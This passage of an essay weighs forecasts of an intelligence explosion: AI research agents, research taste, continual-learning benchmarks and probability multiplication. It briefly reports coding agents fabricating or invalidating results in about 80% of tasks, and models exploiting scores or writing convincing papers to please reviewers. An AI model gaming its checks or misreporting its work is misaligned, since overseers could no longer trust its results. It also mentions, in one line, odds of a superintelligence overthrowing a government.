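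The agents also consulted AI reviewers, which noticed many of the weaknesses that the human reviewers later criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model made the opposite mistake by spending its budget in just over two days, but its paper had similar flaws.

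Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The core team is known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, as it says in the paper. It also reports that its coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on their first conclusions. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, and it notes that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. That restriction may also have lowered Fable 5's result in Epoch AI's test.

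The team also doesn't know how much of the work at AI companies resembles these open questions, and that matters more for an intelligence explosion. If most of that work is improving known scores, agents could speed it up a lot even if they couldn't write a good conference paper.

In both tests, a person had already decided that the question was worth asking. The benchmark in *Into the Unknown* (2026) leaves even less to the agent's taste, because it also supplies the research direction so that a failure can't come from a bad idea. None of the three tests covers a research director's choice between whole lines of work. That would be hard to test, because years may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was right.

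### The argument from mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will soon be able to do all of this. His case, in Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, runs roughly as follows:

1. AI advanced extremely fast in mathematics because people and computers can check the answers.
2. AI companies can check much of AI research too, by training a model and measuring it.
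3. AI research rewards the strengths that AI has shown in mathematics, which are persistence and a talent for connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.
4. So AI will soon match the best human AI researchers.

The first premise is right about how fast AI has improved. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026, OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

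Patel quotes an objection from Toby Ord, who sees "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI companies need them less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians want to understand something, and many conjectures matter mainly for the concepts that a proof might lead to. A company can use a training recipe that works even if nobody understands it. This is a good reply, and it implies that a machine that only solves well-posed problems could be more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

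The second premise is weaker, because training methods are less like proofs than the argument requires. A proof-checking program gives the same verdict on a proof every time, so resubmitting a faulty proof won't get it accepted. A company has to run a training method to check it, and the score depends partly on chance. In Epoch AI's test, repeated runs raised the score of a useless method. A method's score may also change when the model gets larger or when the company combines the method with others.

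Somebody also has to choose what to measure. Cindy Wu objects that most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers with several measures: how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

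The first of these takes few resources but misses much of what reinforcement learning adds. The general relativity test would reveal much more about a learning method, but each attempt would require training a new model from scratch. The measures that best capture general ability may therefore allow far fewer attempts than a proof checker does.

Patel adds that a better learning method usually helps with more than the task its inventors had in mind. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also works well for predicting text and generating images. He also points out that public training data has improved mainly through better filtering and artificial text, which AI researchers can produce without expertise in other subjects. That answers part of Wu's objection, but it is less convincing for the practice problems used in reinforcement learning, where the model learns to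 exploit a badly chosen score.

### How much of AI research is search

Patel's evidence for the third premise is the transformer. Its core mechanism, attention, lets a model pick out the relevant parts of a text. Researchers were already using attention before the transformer paper appeared in 2017, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Patel takes this as a sign that AI researchers could make many more discoveries by persistently trying combinations.

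The same history can support the opposite view. Many capable people had the transformer's ingredients for two years, so perhaps the scarce skill was seeing which ones to combine. The right ingredients are easier to list afterwards, when nobody has to consider all the wrong ones. The example would support Patel more clearly if researchers had missed the transformer because they lacked time to try things.

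A more recent comparison comes from the speedrun described in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In October 2024, human researchers cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes with Muon, an original way of adjusting the model's numbers during training. In a separate project in January 2026, AI rewrote a calculation used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and made it more than 15% better than the best human versions. The expert engineers who had set the task said the strategy was similar to that of the best people, "but executed better". These are only two cases, but they fit the pattern in the tests, where AI was better at carrying out ideas than at coming up with them.

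Ord doubts that search will be enough. He argues that AI research involves noticing important conceptual problems and inventing new designs as well as running experiments, and that current systems haven't shown they can do this. His examples of the ideas involved are connectionism, which builds intelligence from networks of simple units, and the view that intelligence is a form of compression. Nobody would have reached connectionism by making small changes to a rule-based program and keeping those that raised its score, because the early networks scored worse for a long time.

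If AI needs another idea of this kind before it can match the best researchers, the explosion could be delayed until someone has that idea, even if automated experiments speed up everything else. But AI may not need one, because today's methods might improve through search alone until they produce a model that can have such ideas itself. Patel's argument requires only this second possibility, and we can't tell whether it is realistic from either the speed of AI in mathematics or the history of connectionism.

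In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect search on checkable tasks to bring fast progress on narrow goals, such as making models cheaper to run, but not an intelligence explosion. In Tadepalli's terms, this progress would help with the efficiency condition but might leave the capability condition unmet.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in September that an intelligence explosion is not imminent, as Smith (2026) recalls in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out six weeks after Naam's essay, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because a single speed-up need not lead to an explosion.

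### Replacing taste with many cheap trials

A company with plenty of AI labour might not need good taste if each trial took little compute, because it could try everything. But some realistic trials take a lot. OpenRSI, a benchmark project for AI research agents, lists a language-model training task that takes 18,432 GPU-hours per run, six times as much as each model had for its whole project in Epoch AI's test.

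Suppose a company has about a million GPU-hours, enough for 54 runs of that size. If a team has good taste, 10% of the ideas it picks work, compared with 1% for a team with poor taste. Suppose each team also gets another million GPU-hours for 100,000 small trials of ten GPU-hours each, which it uses to choose ideas for full-size runs. Assume that the small trials pass every idea that works and 5% of those that don't.

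| | Successes from 54 full-size runs | The same, after 100,000 small trials |
|---|---|---|
| Good taste (10% of ideas work) | 5.4 | 37 |
| Poor taste (1% of ideas work) | 0.5 | 9 |

With the small trials, the team with poor taste does better than the other team originally did. The trials also shrink the advantage of good taste from tenfold to about fourfold, so running many small trials can make up for some lack of taste.

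The benefit depends on how well a small trial predicts a large one. If half of the bad ideas passed, instead of 5%, the team with poor taste would get only about one success from its 54 runs, and the team with good taste would get about ten. Repeating the small trials would remove lucky results, but it wouldn't expose ideas that work only in small models. Small trials can also miss ideas that work only in large models, including some of the most valuable ones. Both teams would also need 100,000 different ideas, and the later ones would have to be as good as the earlier ones.

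Designing a small trial that predicts the result of a large one also takes research taste. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did this badly, rejecting promising ideas after weak tests.

AI could also learn taste directly, if developers had a reliable way to score it. Kirgis and colleagues note that the AI reviewers kept rejecting the agents' drafts, which suggests that such reviewers could provide a training signal. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Reviewers that see only the paper are easy to mislead. *Into the Unknown* cites an earlier benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in roughly 80% of tasks. A model trained to satisfy such a reviewer might learn to write convincing papers without getting better at choosing experiments.

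### When forecasters expect it

Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. That fits the AI Futures Project's forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027.

Other forecasters have given odds for something more demanding than research taste. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Daniel Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Such an AI would also be better than the best AI researchers, so the chance that AI matches their research taste by then should be at least as high. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a one in three chance, if nothing slows progress down, of superintelligence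 powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year.

These forecasts require AI to improve very quickly from the level that tests found in the summer and autumn of 2026. That isn't absurd, since AI improved about as quickly at mathematics, and Owen and Bye think recent models score far better on their task than models from a year earlier would have. A delay of a few years would also lower the probability for the end of 2039 less than the probability for 2028. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If he means the automation of all human work, AI would probably match the best AI researchers before then, so even his forecast is compatible with a better than even chance that AI matches them by the end of 2039.

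## Learning on the job and working without clear scores

People who doubt that AI will soon match the best researchers often point to three abilities that more training of the usual kind might never produce. Continual learning means improving through use without forgetting earlier lessons. Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves from each example or attempt. Generalization beyond checkable tasks means doing well at work that a computer can't score, after training mostly on work that it can.

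Current AI models are weak, for different reasons, at learning from a single example, remembering what they learn on the job, and improving at work that nobody scores. A new nurse can do all three. A nurse who is told once which patients react badly to a certain drug still remembers a month later. Within a year, the nurse can also judge when a frightened family needs a longer talk, although nobody marks those talks right or wrong.

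### Scores for separate abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how far AI was from the abilities of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a well-established theory of human intelligence, weighted each at 10%, and scored two OpenAI models on tasks adapted from human psychological tests. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja (a coauthor of the first paper) and Hiscott (2025) then judged how hard each remaining gap would be to close. They distinguished between ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" such as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024, and a paradigm shift on the scale of the transformer.

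| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | What Khoja and Hiscott think it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% | Nothing more |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% | Nothing more |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | Nothing more |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% | Ordinary engineering |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% | Ordinary engineering |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% | A standard breakthrough |
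| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% | Ordinary engineering |
| Vision | 0% | 4% | Ordinary engineering |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% | Ordinary engineering |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Ordinary engineering |
| Total | 27% | 57% | |

Their optimism about most of the gaps rests on recent trends. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8%. People average 88.9%.

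Khoja and Hiscott don't give separate odds for closing each gap. But Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model that can't store long-term memories scores at most 90%, so these forecasts imply at least the same odds that somebody will have closed more than half of the memory gap by each date.

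In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, which newer models have long since overtaken.

A simple total can also hide a severe weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores so that one good score can't make up for a very bad one. GPT-5's memory retrieval scored 67% for fluency and zero for avoiding invented facts, which gives an average of 33.5% but a geometric mean of 0.1%.

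### Continual learning

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built from professional work, defines continual learning as an update to a system:

(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e)

- θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- s is everything the system stores outside the model, such as notes and saved procedures.
- e is new experience, including any feedback.
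- U is the procedure that turns experience into changes.

The changes count as continual learning if they improve later work and preserve earlier abilities. Training a network on a new task changes θ and may overwrite what the network learned from old tasks. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. Most current agents therefore leave θ alone and change only s. They keep their whole history in the context (the text a model can read at once), write notes to themselves, or search a store of past experience for whatever seems relevant.

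*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests how well these workarounds perform. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question but scores higher if it uses fewer, so it helps to remember how the database works. Halfway through, the tables get new names, and the agent has to notice that some of its knowledge is out of date.

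A good score wouldn't by itself show learning, since a clever agent might need few queries from the start. So the benchmark compares each system with the same system starting every question afresh:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context had the highest average gain, 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad instead. The most expensive system, in which GPT-5.4 maintained a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6%, less than half of what GPT-5.4 gained from its plain history. Agents often stuck with early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. On a task about medical studies they learned almost nothing, although experts had confirmed there was a pattern to learn.

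Keeping the full history works best, but it can't last long because the agent has to reread all of it. If each working day adds the same amount of text, the agent has about 250 times as much to read after a year as after its first day. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the method to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to a real job. It has 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in one professional role, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. These figures don't isolate learning, although *Continual Learning Exam* presents them as evidence of how hard sustained learning is. An agent that learned nothing and had a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would get similar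 results, passing 46% of the assignments and completing 24% of the tasks. If later assignments are harder, a constant pass rate could mean that the agent was learning. Only a comparison with a memoryless version of the same agent could show whether it was.

Neither benchmark has tested systems that update their weights as they work, though researchers proposed several methods for doing this in 2025 and 2026. According to Asawa and colleagues, the usual tests of these methods cover text prediction, absorbing new facts, or learning a new task from a prepared training set. None of those tests shows whether a system gets better at a job by doing it. The results on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* also predate the newest models. In July 2026, its leaderboard had 12 systems, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 still in first place.

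### Sample efficiency

A board game is a simple test of sample efficiency. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* reports that leading models played Earthborne Rangers 30 times without improving and scored far below expert humans. A model might fail to improve because it drew no lessons from each game, or because it drew good lessons but didn't carry them into the next one. Giving a model the complete records of 30 games and then testing it on a 31st would separate these two explanations.

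Developers work around poor sample efficiency by training a model on so many environments that a new one will probably resemble one it has already seen. They also no longer need people to write every practice problem. Liu and colleagues describe two systems that generate their own. Absolute Zero generates reasoning tasks and checks the answers by running code, while R-Zero trains one model to set problems and another to solve them. These methods need fewer human examples, but they still need many attempts and a reliable way to check each one.

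Needing many more attempts than a person is no obstacle for an AI when attempts are quick. Suppose an AI needs 10,000 attempts to learn something that a person learns in 50. If each attempt is a one-minute simulation, 1,000 copies of the AI will finish in ten minutes. If each attempt is a six-month field trial and there are 100 sites, the AI needs 50 years, while the person needs six months because all 50 trials can run at once.

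### Work that no computer can mark

A company could test whether training a model on problems with checkable answers also improves its work on problems without them. It would train one copy of the model only on mathematics and programming problems, then ask experienced lawyers to compare the copy's legal advice with the original model's, without knowing which was which. If they preferred the copy's advice, something it learned from the checkable problems would have carried over to legal work.

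The main workaround for the lack of clear scores is to turn expert judgement into a checklist. *Continual Learning Exam*, which more than 50 professionals helped create, does this for 600 assignments, with 16,125 criteria in total, or about 27 per assignment. An AI evaluator checks the criteria one at a time. The paper also suggests using the same material to train models.

A checklist covers only what its writers thought of in advance. A report on whether to buy a company could satisfy all 27 criteria and still recommend a disastrous purchase. Liu and colleagues warn that when criteria differ from the real goal, repeatedly improving a system to meet them can move it away from that goal. Having a model criticise its own work isn't a safe substitute, because without outside evidence its corrections sometimes make the work worse.

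Evidence about how far skills carry over is mixed. AI agents have failed to turn their engineering skill into acceptable papers on open research questions. But some apparent failures of reasoning are caused by trouble perceiving images. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they got the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images, which put them above most people.

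Many tasks without an automatic score have a measurable outcome, but it arrives late. The buyer of a company finds out within a few years whether the purchase paid off. For such tasks, weak generalization and poor sample efficiency make each other worse, because AI can't rely on skills learned on other tasks and can't get enough examples to learn the task directly.

### Does AI need a new approach?

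Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a strong ability compensates for a missing one and makes a model seem more general than it is. They think long contexts and external search can't replace a memory that changes with experience, although a module that keeps adjusting a model's weights might provide such a memory.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that AI may need more fundamental advances to understand how the physical world behaves. In October 2025, the best models were only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video showed something physically possible. LeCun's alternative is a world model, which predicts what will happen in an environment so that a system can plan. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes a world model that Ying Wang developed with LeCun and others. This model adjusts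 its predictions during planning, for example when an object turns out to be lighter than expected.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects that today's models learn mainly by imitating what people wrote. Sutton thinks intelligence comes from pursuing goals and learning from the consequences throughout life. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, also expects a different approach to overtake language models, and thinks it could go from unimpressive to superhuman very quickly. If so, the progress of current models is weak evidence of when an explosion will come, and it could come late and still be sudden.

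The opposite case relies partly on how earlier objections of this kind turned out. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo says that supposed limitations have been overcome one after another over the past ten years. Patel points out that the progress of the past 15 years didn't take much new theory. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that ideas very close to existing ones might make continual learning possible, for example by updating a model's weights as it reads its context.

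The record is good evidence against the claim that any limitation is permanent. It is weaker evidence about memory, because GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 and none of those points came from storing memories. Results on *Continual Learning Bench* also suggest that learning from experience doesn't simply improve with general ability. With their full history in context, Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 6.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gained more than the larger Claude Opus 4.7, though that difference is within the margin of error.

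The dispute is partly about words. If someone adds a weight-updating memory to a transformer and it works, Amodei could call it an extension of existing methods and Sutton could call it a step towards learning from experience. A forecast depends instead on how long it will take to find something that works and whether an intelligence explosion requires it.

### What automated AI research would need

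Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" as AI that can do all of AI research and development without people, and they say it could arrive before or after AGI. So a system could be very weak at some of the ten abilities they use to define AGI and still start an intelligence explosion.

Continual learning looks the least necessary of the three because, as Kokotajlo argues, notes and frequent retraining might replace it. If a company retrains its model every three months and a typical project takes six weeks, the notes don't have to last long. Retraining would probably also become more frequent as research sped up. The difficulty is turning the notes into better judgement, since a log of 1,000 failed experiments doesn't show which of them deserved another try.

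Sample efficiency matters most for the biggest decisions. Small experiments are plentiful, but a company can afford very few full-size training runs a year. An agent that needs thousands of examples to learn which methods work at full size will never get enough. It would have to learn from small runs instead, which helps only if their results predict the results of full-size runs.

AI research requires some judgement on questions whose answers can't be checked, because somebody has to decide what to measure and which lines of work to pursue. People could keep making those decisions for a while, but the time this took them would eventually limit the pace of research.

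Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to match leading experts at virtually everything, so it needs much more from all three abilities. The strict definition makes this a little easier by allowing three months and a large technology company's resources for preparation. An AI that learns slowly could use that time to train for a job in advance, if there were enough examples of it.

### From AI research to every other field

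Lifland and colleagues expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Tadepalli reports that they give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of that year. Patel expects AI to match or exceed the best human experts in every field by 2030. Both forecasts assume that once AI masters AI research, it will quickly master everything else.

Tadepalli objects that the recent evidence doesn't support this step. METR's assessment of Anthropic concerned the automation of AI research. Many people who expect a long wait accept that this automation may come soon. They still expect a long wait afterward, because AI would have to collect data in fields where data arrive slowly. The assessment gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds it plausible that work without clear scores will be a bottleneck, but has not studied the question enough to take a firm position.

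The objection is correct about the evidence, and little in the forecasters' own model counters it. The AI Futures Project calls its translation from AI research skill to general ability "very rough". The model also assumes that data improve in step with algorithms. In December 2025, Lifland expected the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's forecast, partly because of possible data shortages.

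The delay caused by slow data would depend on how many rounds of feedback a field requires. Suppose the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives at the end of 2027, and AI then needs three rounds of real-world results to match the best experts in a field. If each round takes two years, AI can't match them before the end of 2033, however fast its software improves. If one round is enough, the earliest date is the end of 2029.

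Companies could shorten the delay by paying top experts to demonstrate and explain their work, so that AI can learn what they know before it has to discover anything new. They can do this in many fields at once and start before AI research is automated. Better sample efficiency would also reduce the number of rounds, and automated researchers could work on improving it. But no algorithm can supply facts that nobody has recorded, or reveal after one year how a five-year project will turn out.

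This kind of delay would affect a forecast for the end of 2039 much less than one for 2027, and it wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion from starting.

### Could automated researchers find what is missing?

Continual learning and sample efficiency are research problems, so automated researchers might solve them if AI can automate research without having those abilities first. For example, if notes and frequent retraining are enough for AI research, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive first and then invent the kind of continual learning that a doctor or manager needs.

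The reply is circular if automated research itself requires the missing ability, because automated researchers would then need the ability before they could develop it. The five-tier hierarchy in *Continual Learning Exam* would make the reply circular. An agent must manage its own learning and adapt it to unfamiliar fields (the first three tiers) before it can design research (the fourth) and choose research problems (the fifth). But the paper defines this order and has not tested whether AI must develop this way. AI's recent results in mathematics suggest that it can do some original research without completing the lower tiers.

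Another version of the reply doesn't need full automation, because AI that can do only part of the research could still help people find the missing method sooner. Suppose that without AI's help, people would find it in December 2038, twelve years from now.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up of that share | The method arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | December 2038 |
| All | 1.3 times | Early 2036 |
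| All | 3 times | December 2030 |
| Half | 3 times | December 2034 |
| Half | Unlimited | December 2032 |

This argument isn't circular, but it supports a smaller speedup. If half of the work is thinking that AI can't help with, automation can bring the method forward by at most six years.

How much AI can help also depends on whether a computer can recognise success, which it often can for continual learning and sample efficiency. An automated researcher could try thousands of memory designs and keep those that increase the gain on a benchmark, although it might find designs that suit only that benchmark. It is much harder to search for methods that improve judgement on uncheckable tasks, because evaluating each method would itself take that kind of judgement. People could provide it, but a panel of lawyers can't review thousands of versions of a model. The reply is therefore weakest for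 the ability that Top-Expert-Dominating AI most clearly needs.

One experiment has come close to testing the reply. Asawa and colleagues list learning by self-distillation among the methods that might help systems learn from experience, and Epoch AI's InnovationEval challenged AI models to match that method. None fully succeeded, so in the autumn of 2026 AI could not yet reliably find even a method of this kind on its own.

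## From required breakthroughs to a probability

An intelligence explosion can't be more likely than its least likely requirement, and how much less likely it is depends on how the requirements are related. Forecasters turn a list of requirements into a probability in two main ways. They multiply the chances of the requirements, or they estimate each missing breakthrough's chance of arriving in any one year and calculate the chance over many years.

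### Multiplying the requirements

For three requirements A, B and C, the rule is:

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

Each factor is the chance that one requirement is met, given that the earlier ones are met. For example, someone might put the chance of automated engineering by the end of 2039 at 90%, the chance of expert research taste once engineering is automated at 70%, and the chance of returns to software research above 1, given both, at 50%. The chance of all three is then about 32%.

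*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applied this method to a much longer list. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI, and Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK. They wrote the paper for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, whose demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) required it to do nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took human cost to mean $25 an hour, and they also required AGI to be in large-scale use by 2043.

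| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Does an intelligence explosion need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | Only for AI research |
| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | Only for AI research |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | No, a higher cost could do |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | No |
| Huge growth in chips and electricity | 46% | Not to start |
| Regulation doesn't delay it past 2043 | 70% | Yes |
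| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay | 90% | Yes |
| War doesn't | 70% | Yes |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | Yes |
| Economic depressions don't | 95% | Yes |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** | |

The 16% comes from a comparison with the human brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that AI doing as much computation as a brain would cost about $1 million an hour on 2023 hardware. Reaching $25 an hour would take a 40,000-fold reduction. They expected chips to become at most about 100 times as cost-effective within 15 years, so the AI would also have to use several hundred times less computation than a brain.

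The 0.4% estimate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* is of little use for predicting an intelligence explosion, because half of the steps on its list concern what AI must do for the whole economy. Leaving out the steps for robots and for chips and electricity raises the product to 1.4%, and leaving out those for cost and fast learning as well raises it to 23%. The difference shows how much the 0.4% depends on the paper's definition of transformative AGI, but the 23% isn't a forecast of an explosion, which has requirements of its own. In an online discussion of the paper, its authors agreed that they would have given higher odds for a less demanding definition.

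### What has happened since 2023

Events have tested several of the paper's assumptions. It treats self-driving cars as evidence that AI struggles with rare situations, and calls it "not obvious" that AI drivers will match people in cost and quality by 2043. In November 2026, Fortune reported (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) that Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week. By the company's own analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But rare situations still cause trouble, and Waymo had just paused freeway rides across the United States after several cars drove into a construction closure.

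The paper's hardware figures were too cautious for the first few years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called it aggressive to assume that Nvidia's data-centre revenue would keep growing by 50% a year until 2042. At that rate, revenue would have roughly quadrupled between early 2023 and autumn 2026. It grew about 27-fold, from about $4 billion to about $108 billion a quarter, according to Xinhua's November 2026 report *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Growth could still slow enough to bring the 20-year average below 50%.

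The cost estimate is harder to judge because nobody has built an AI that can do nearly every human job. But in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol did the engineering for an open research project at about $60 an hour. AI can evidently do a good deal of skilled work with far less computation than the paper attributes to a brain.

The step on fast learning has partly held up. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that people learn most jobs through decades of trial and error in the real world, and that AI would need a quicker method. AI now has one for programming and mathematics, where computers can score millions of attempts. Their argument still stands for work whose results take months or years to appear. Their remark that language models can't learn continuously also still stands, judging by weak results on continual-learning benchmarks.

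### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics often object that such calculations make an event look too unlikely by dividing it into many stages, an error called the multiple-stage fallacy. The formula is correct, so any mistake must be in the probabilities or in the list of stages.

One common mistake is to estimate the chance of each stage from today's point of view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, used the example of Donald Trump's first campaign. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, or less than 2% overall. After Trump had passed four of them, the same figures implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave about 75%. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a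 forecaster must estimate each later stage on the assumption that every earlier one succeeded.

Technological requirements can also share a cause, in which case multiplying their separate probabilities can understate the chance of meeting them all. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the algorithms for advanced AI turn out to be efficient. If they do, low running costs and a sufficient supply of chips each have an independent 90% chance, and if they don't, each has a 10% chance. Each requirement then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the two gives 25%. The true chance of getting both is 41%, because low running costs would be a sign that the algorithms are efficient, which raises the chance of enough chips to 82%.

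A reader raised this point about chips and running costs in the same online discussion. The authors replied that they had allowed for it, and that their estimate for chip production would have been much lower if they had not assumed success at the earlier steps.

Another mistake is to treat a step as essential when something else could make up for it. A critic in the discussion compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average. That gives 1 in 32, or 3%, when the right answer is 50%. Better algorithms can similarly make up for a shortage of chips, and more capable AI can make up for clumsier robots.

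The critic also asked why war should be a separate factor when it only makes AI harder to build. The authors replied that their 70% is the chance that no war delays AGI past the deadline, and that most wars wouldn't cause such a delay. Multiplying is valid on that reading, but the right figure depends on how long before the deadline AI would otherwise be ready. A five-year delay would make AI miss the deadline if it would otherwise be ready in 2041, but not if it would be ready in 2035. The authors expected AGI to arrive close to the deadline if it arrived in time.

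The authors suggested that their main disagreement with the critic was about how fast AI would improve itself, and the critic agreed. If AI takes over research early, it makes most of the later steps easier at once. The 0.4% estimate therefore depends on the assumption that nothing much like an intelligence explosion happens first, so it can't be evidence against one.

The last mistake is to set every factor too low. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this, because they hesitate to call anything 90% likely. The market's 75% for Trump implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance at the convention, and both estimates would have sounded rash. Small differences in each of ten factors greatly change their product. Ten factors of 58% give 0.4%, which is the paper's result, while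 ten of 79% give about 10% and ten of 93% give 48%.

### Leaving out a step that matters

People who know about the multiple-stage fallacy may drop steps too readily. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, and that medical schools should stop training them. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that radiologists were in short supply in 2022. AI had become good at recognising patterns in images, but the job also includes noticing diseases that a doctor may have seen only once, and discussing findings with other doctors. A forecast that left out those tasks could be wrong about the job even if it was right about image recognition.

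An estimate that leaves out a required step is too high and should be multiplied by the probability of that step. Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a 90% chance because coding is nearly automated. If the explosion also needs research taste, which has only a 40% chance of arriving in time, the right figure is 90% × 40%, or 36%.

Counting alternative routes can inflate a probability. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this error as the opposite of the first. Suppose a forecaster lists ten independent ways in which AI could get past a missing ability and gives each a 7% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is then 52%. If the true figure for each is 2%, the chance is 18%. A forecaster should therefore ask what would happen if each step failed, and whether there is evidence that each alternative route works.

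### Breakthroughs as arrivals

A list of steps doesn't show when each one will happen. The other method is to assign a missing breakthrough a probability of arriving each year.

In an online comment in July 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a widely repeated rate of "maybe like 8%/yr" for breakthroughs that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two, after some scaling up and adjustment. His examples were online (continual) learning and "neuralese", in which a model reasons in internal numbers instead of written words. He agreed that practising on more software tasks was unlikely to speed up AI progress beyond its existing trend, but said people should still allow for new breakthroughs.

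So Kokotajlo was describing an extra route to fast progress. He did not say that automated coding, let alone an intelligence explosion, required such a breakthrough. His 8% figure was also a rough guess, made when he expected automation later than he does now. The AI Futures Project reports that in early 2026 he moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and he has since moved it earlier again. But 8% is a convenient figure for working out what a yearly rate implies if an explosion does need a breakthrough.

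This calculation assumes that each year has an 8% chance of bringing one breakthrough, regardless of what happened in other years, and that no year brings more than one. The chance of none in 13 years is then 0.92^13, or 34%, which leaves a 66% chance of at least one by the end of 2039. The chance of at least two is 28%, and of at least three 8%.

These figures assume that breakthroughs come one at a time, with an 8% chance each year of finding the next one. If an explosion needs two breakthroughs, the chance of having both by the end of 2039 is 28% if the second has to wait for the first, but 44% if researchers can look for both at once with an 8% chance a year for each.

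A breakthrough also takes time to use. If companies need two years to build it into a leading model, it has to arrive by the end of 2037, and the probability falls from 66% to 60%.

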